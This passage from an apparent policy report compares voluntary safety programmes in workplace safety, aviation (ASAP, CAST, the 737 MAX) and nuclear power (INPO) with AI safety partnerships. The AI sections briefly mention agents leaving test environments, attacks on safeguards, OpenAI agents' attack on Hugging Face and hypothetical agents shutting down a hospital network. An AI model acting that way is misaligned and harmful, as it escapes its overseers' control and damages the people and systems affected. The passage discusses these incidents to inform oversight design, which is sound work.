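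GAO returned to the subject in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) and found that OSHA could not be sure that only qualified workplaces remained members. GAO looked at 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's files contained no record of what its regional offices had done about those sites' membership. GAO also found that OSHA had no goals or measures for judging how well the programmes worked.

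OSHA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, and later that year it gave its regional offices new instructions on overseeing members. The instructions could improve the records and help remove unsuitable workplaces, but would not show whether membership prevents injuries. By 2013 OSHA had asked only 22 workplaces to leave the programmes, while 979 had left voluntarily. So few expulsions could mean that the entry inspection works well or that OSHA is reluctant to embarrass a member.

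OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) have outlived Performance Track by many years. In October 2013 they had 2,339 members, including those in state-run versions, or about 0.03% of American workplaces. In *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, Coglianese and Nash found that the evidence on VPP supported what they had learned from Performance Track. In 2023 OSHA asked the public how to modernise the programmes, which still had no statute of their own.

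### What carries over to AI

The selection effect almost certainly applies to AI partnerships, since several leading developers had safety frameworks before they signed the EU code. Like the members of Performance Track, these developers may also be unusually eager to engage with outsiders. A company that joins every consortium and signs every summit pledge is clearly good at dealing with governments, but it could still monitor its AI agents poorly.

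The 33/50 studies also show how easily evaluators can mistake the effects of a law for those of a voluntary programme. California and the European Union now require large developers to have safety frameworks. If more companies publish such frameworks in 2027, the White House accord may look successful even if the law required those companies to write them. An evaluator would need to exclude practices that laws require, as Gamper-Rabindran excluded the chemicals that companies had to phase out.

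Short and Toffel's findings on inspection are harder to apply to AI. The EPA could visit a factory and measure its chimney emissions, whereas an AI testing centre usually sees only what a company chooses to show it. The warning about threats may be more relevant. A developer that accepts a federal review because it fears an export-control order may hand over its model on time but volunteer little else.

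The biggest difference between these programmes and AI safety partnerships is measurement. Researchers studying 33/50 and Responsible Care had yearly figures for thousands of factories, including non-participants, and the law required companies to report them. Vidovic and Khanna chose this data partly because earlier research had found that voluntary reports of greenhouse-gas cuts were biased in the companies' favour. Most public information about AI safety is closer to those voluntary reports.

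The harms that worry governments most are also too rare to count. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 15 developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that a partnership halves this risk. The chance of no disaster in five years would be about 47% without the partnership and 69% with it. Five years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the partnership worked, even though halving the risk would be a major achievement.

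Researchers could instead count more frequent events, such as agents leaving their test environments or successful attacks on safeguards, and measure the days between a flaw's discovery and its repair. Workplace safety officials can similarly learn from many small accidents without waiting for a fatal one. But minor AI incidents may have different causes from severe ones, so a drop in minor incidents would not guarantee a drop in severe ones.

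To allow for earlier trends, such counts would need to start before a partnership does and include companies outside it. There may be few outsiders to study, since most leading American developers have already joined several arrangements. A developer that searches its records carefully and reports 40 incidents will also look worse than one that barely looks and reports three. King and Lenox could not rule out a similar distortion even in data that factories were legally required to report.

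## Safety reporting in aviation and peer review in nuclear power

Voluntary safety programmes in aviation and nuclear power have a much better reputation than those for pollution, and people who work on AI often cite them as models. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on both industries to argue that voluntary initiatives by AI companies can serve an important function. The companies' leaders make similar comparisons. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wants an AI agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block a release immediately, while Sam Altman prefers a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

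### How a pilot's report is handled

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American airlines, aircraft and pilots. It can penalise a pilot who breaks a rule, so a pilot whose mistake nobody else noticed has good reason to keep quiet. The FAA created the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to change that. The programme began as a trial with pilots at one airline, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, and is now also open to mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers.

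To set up a programme, an airline signs a memorandum with the FAA and the employees' union, if there is one. Any party can withdraw at any time. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) includes a template, and the agency rejects memoranda that depart from it. The government therefore sets the terms, as in the NIST consortium, but the parties decide individual cases together.

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude and her aircraft climbs 500 feet too high, with no other traffic nearby. Her report would go through these steps:

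1. She sends it to the programme's manager, who usually works for the airline. The manager logs it and passes it to an event review committee, with her name removed if the committee prefers.
2. The committee consists of an airline manager, a representative of the employees and an FAA inspector. They can interview her and investigate what happened.
3. They decide whether to accept the report. Since 2018 the law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it.
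4. If they accept it, they choose a corrective action, such as extra training or counselling. It does not go on her training record.
5. Once she has completed it to the committee's satisfaction, they close the case. If she doesn't complete it, they exclude the report and she loses her protection.

The committee works by consensus, so each member must find a decision acceptable, though not necessarily the best one. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides. This gives the three sides a strong reason to settle, and the regulator keeps its legal authority if they fail.

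The protection also has limits.

| Committee's decision | Possible consequences for the employee | What the FAA may use against them |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the report | Corrective action, but no FAA penalty | Nothing |
| Excludes it as reckless, deliberate or repeated conduct | FAA investigation and penalty | Basic facts, such as the date and flight number, as a lead for its own inquiry |
| Excludes it because of crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification | FAA penalty, company discipline or prosecution | The whole report |

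An airline can still discipline someone if it learns of the event independently. A report is never too late if nobody else knew about the event, because the FAA would not otherwise have learned of it.

The programme gives the committee less power over the airline than over the pilot. If a confusing checklist caused the first officer's mistake, the committee can recommend a new one, but the airline can change or reject the recommendation. The manager must record the reason, so the FAA can at least see that the airline refused.

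The FAA's leniency toward crews that report their mistakes helps it learn about hazards. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a 2017 case in which an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower, then reported the mistake. The crew explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled the next crew too. Punishing the pilots would not have fixed the box and might have discouraged them from speaking freely.

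Mills and Reiss (2014), in *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, found that voluntary disclosure gives the FAA information about an airline's safety culture as well as about particular risks. For example, an inspector who has sat on a committee for two years could tell whether the airline's managers usually look for the cause of a mistake or for someone to blame. The agency may learn less about safety culture if inspectors use their right, under the 2020 rules, to skip meetings about routine reports.

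FAA officials have called ASAP "the crown jewel of voluntary safety programs", according to a 2011 dissertation by Russell Mills quoted in NLR's *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*. But Mills thought several problems kept the agency from getting the programme's full benefit. In Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA*, he also warned that without the threat of a fine, companies would have no incentive to disclose anything.

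### Pooled data and the fall in deaths

An unusual event that one airline sees only once may prove to be part of a pattern when fifty airlines pool their data. Since about 2008, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined voluntary reports with data from aircraft recorders and other sources. By 2018 its data came from operators responsible for 99% of American commercial airline flights.

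The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, uses these data to choose safety measures. Airlines adopt the measures voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check that each airline has considered the risks and can monitor it more closely if it hasn't. Government and industry also share the leadership. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) describes a newer body that evolved from the ASIAS board and works with CAST and similar teams. This body has one chair from industry and one from the FAA.

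For example, airliners carry a system that alerts pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that it sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to distrust it. ASIAS analysts found what triggered the false alarms, CAST developed two measures to reduce them, and reports of false alarms fell. No single airline could easily have done all of this.

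The claim that CAST made flying much safer overall is harder to test. Matthews (2007) writes in *A Stellar CAST* that a White House commission set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The FAA reports that the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Slides on the website of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, show 2,251 fewer deaths between 1998 and 2015 than predicted, but that figure depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

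The FAA credits the improvement to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Oster, Strong and Zorn also attribute better airline safety to many factors, including better aircraft and electronics. According to industry figures they cite, the worldwide accident rate fell by 42% between 2000 and about 2010. Some of the American improvement would therefore probably have happened without CAST. Participants in the data programme operate nearly all American commercial flights, so the airlines outside it fly too little to make a good comparison.

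### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Aviation's reporting systems had collected many warnings of the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reviewed the data from those systems for its report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

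Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline employees filed 16,116 ASAP reports related to the airport, and pilots described close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters in 85 of them. Other data show that from October 2021 to December 2024, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

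Many of these encounters may have been safe, because the count includes cases where a pilot could see the other aircraft and was keeping clear of it. The airport also had fewer collision-avoidance warnings per flight than the national average, so a simple comparison with other airports would have been reassuring. But nobody routinely combined the main sources of data on how close aircraft came to each other. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA had evidence of repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. Local air traffic controllers had also raised concerns and made recommendations that the agency did not follow.

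Confidentiality made outside checking difficult. Because ASAP reports are protected data, even the accident investigators could get only high-level summaries from ASIAS. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended a public database of close encounters, which would let outsiders look for dangerous patterns without reading any pilot's report. The FAA (2026) announced a new safety office to bring its scattered safety data into one system. In July 2026, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy was still pressing for action on the open recommendations (Homendy, 2026).

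The FAA's 2025 proposal for its new safety team would keep more information confidential, including whether an airline has adopted a recommended safety measure. The FAA argues that companies would otherwise share less. That is a strong reason to protect a pilot's account of a mistake, but a weaker reason to hide whether an airline did what it volunteered to do.

### When Boeing checked its own aircraft

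An FAA inspector has a seat on every ASAP committee. The agency kept much less control when it let Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. It had reason to delegate, since it has never had enough engineers to examine every detail of a new airliner. But during the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing managed the employees who did this work for the FAA.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

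The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020) blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA. The committee also found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA sometimes failed to tell it about problems they knew of. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

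An international panel of aviation regulators had reached a similar conclusion in 2019. It found that FAA staff had received information about MCAS in fragments, so they did not understand the system well enough to assess it independently. The FAA could refuse certification, but it could not use that power well without knowing what to ask about.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about software like MCAS, required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. These changes address the causes fairly directly, but an expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's new structure still left room for retaliation. The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for 737 MAX aircraft, and restored part of that authority only in September 2025.

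The companies that signed the White House accord have more freedom than Boeing had, because they choose their own auditors and no agency has to approve their products. An AI auditor who sees only what a company's staff pass on could miss a dangerous function, as the FAA did with Boeing.

### Inspection by peers at nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. By the end of 1979, the American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants.

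Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO worked. INPO's teams, which include engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch the staff at work, discuss problems with the managers and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees describes a closed annual meeting at which its president showed them to the chief executives. A chief executive whose plant had done badly then had to face the others, who knew that another accident could ruin them all.

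Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to care about INPO's ratings. They must belong to INPO to get cover from the industry's own insurer, which considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Reddy explains in an essay on AI and insurance that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes every reactor operator liable for extra premiums after a major accident at any plant. Each utility therefore has a financial stake in how safely the others run their plants.

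Peer pressure sometimes failed without help from the government. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company that ran it did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing.

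Plants became more reliable. By the industry's count, the typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. According to the US Energy Information Administration, reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. These figures don't isolate INPO's contribution, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that selling plants to competitive companies and grouping them under fewer owners raised operating performance by about 10%. Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through most of the reactor lid's thickness, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

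INPO defends secrecy by arguing that staff would be less candid if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for access to safety reports that INPO had given the NRC on condition that they stay confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, holding that the government could withhold information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish.

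The ruling protected candour, but people who live near a badly rated plant still cannot learn its rating. The NRC reduces the problem by publishing its own inspection findings, so the public doesn't have to rely on INPO. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and no other federal agency regularly reports on them.

INPO may also find it harder to persuade companies that did not live through its early years. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that newcomers to the industry are more likely to see it as red tape. Most of the dozens of organisations considering new American reactors have never built one. INPO's supplier programme includes reactor vendors, several of them new companies, but they have not yet seen what INPO can do for them.

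### Whether AI companies meet the same conditions

These arrangements worked partly because each company suffered from the others' accidents, people could report mistakes safely, a regulator could stop operations, and the same people dealt with one another for years.

AI companies share some of the damage when one of them fails. After the agent break-ins of summer 2026, officials investigated several developers, and California proposed new duties for all large ones. But OpenAI's competitors did not have to pay for its attack on Hugging Face, and customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could switch to a competitor. In 1979 most nuclear utilities had local monopolies, so a neighbour's accident brought them no new customers. A law like Price-Anderson could give AI companies a stronger common interest. Under such a law, if OpenAI's agents shut down a hospital network, Google and Anthropic would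 have to pay part of the cost. Insurers would struggle to set the premiums, though, because they have no long record of AI accidents.

Supporters of the nuclear comparison can argue that the AI industry is small enough for its leaders to supervise one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules could focus on five to ten companies, and that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* counters that expertise is spreading quickly and that better algorithms may reduce the need for scarce chips. Although that article is about non-proliferation, its argument suggests a limit to peer review. Today's leading developers could become very good at checking one another and still miss a newcomer whose system causes an accident.

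Protection for people who report mistakes would, in theory, be fairly easy to copy. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet could report it to a committee with members from the company, its staff and CAISSI. The engineer would keep their job if the mistake was honest, and other developers would learn about the fault without learning whose it was. Such a system might have revealed the early signs of trouble at OpenAI, where unusual activity began two months before the attack.

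But the FAA can offer leniency because it can punish. No American federal law makes AI developers report such an incident, so CAISI has no penalty to waive. The European Commission can fine developers, so it has more leniency to offer. The company would also need some protection from lawsuits, or its lawyers might discourage staff from reporting anything a victim could use in court. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists changes to the legal framework among the reasons for aviation's success, alongside a strong safety culture and shared data.

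The largest difference in the United States is that no authority licenses AI. The FAA can ground an airline and the NRC can shut down a reactor, while CAISI can only advise. The government did take Anthropic's Fable offline with an export order, but the order was sudden and its grounds were not published, which makes it a poor substitute for a licence with known conditions.

Lawfare suggests another way to back cooperation with authority, pointing to self-regulatory bodies in finance such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose rules bind its members but need government approval. The Frontier Model Forum already coordinates risk management among most leading American developers, but it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also likes the FINRA approach, according to Axios. He would start with voluntary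 reviews before release and might later make them a condition of selling an AI model. A developer that joined at the voluntary stage would know that the reviews might become mandatory, much as utilities knew that the NRC backed INPO.

Some AI partnerships involve repeated contact. The UK AI Security Institute met OpenAI's engineers about once a week in mid-2025, which is probably more often than many ASAP committees meet. Mills and Reiss argue in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* that a free flow of information depends on trust, which both sides have to build and maintain. The American centre has had difficulty doing so, with two directors leaving in three months and several senior officials expected to move to the White House.

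Peer inspection would be harder to arrange than reporting. A utility loses little when a visiting engineer sees how it maintains its pumps, but a visitor from Google could learn valuable secrets from a week inside Anthropic. Independent evaluators could inspect the companies instead, and the chief executives could still see one another's ratings. The executives would have to be careful about antitrust law if they discussed delaying a release, a problem that nuclear utilities with separate territories rarely faced.

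AI companies would also need to agree on what to report. A pilot knows that climbing 500 feet too high is a mistake, but two AI researchers may disagree about whether an agent's attempt to use an unexpected website was a malfunction or a resourceful way to do its task. Even in aviation, the FAA had collected reports for decades without an objective definition of a close encounter between aircraft, and the NTSB recommended that it create one.
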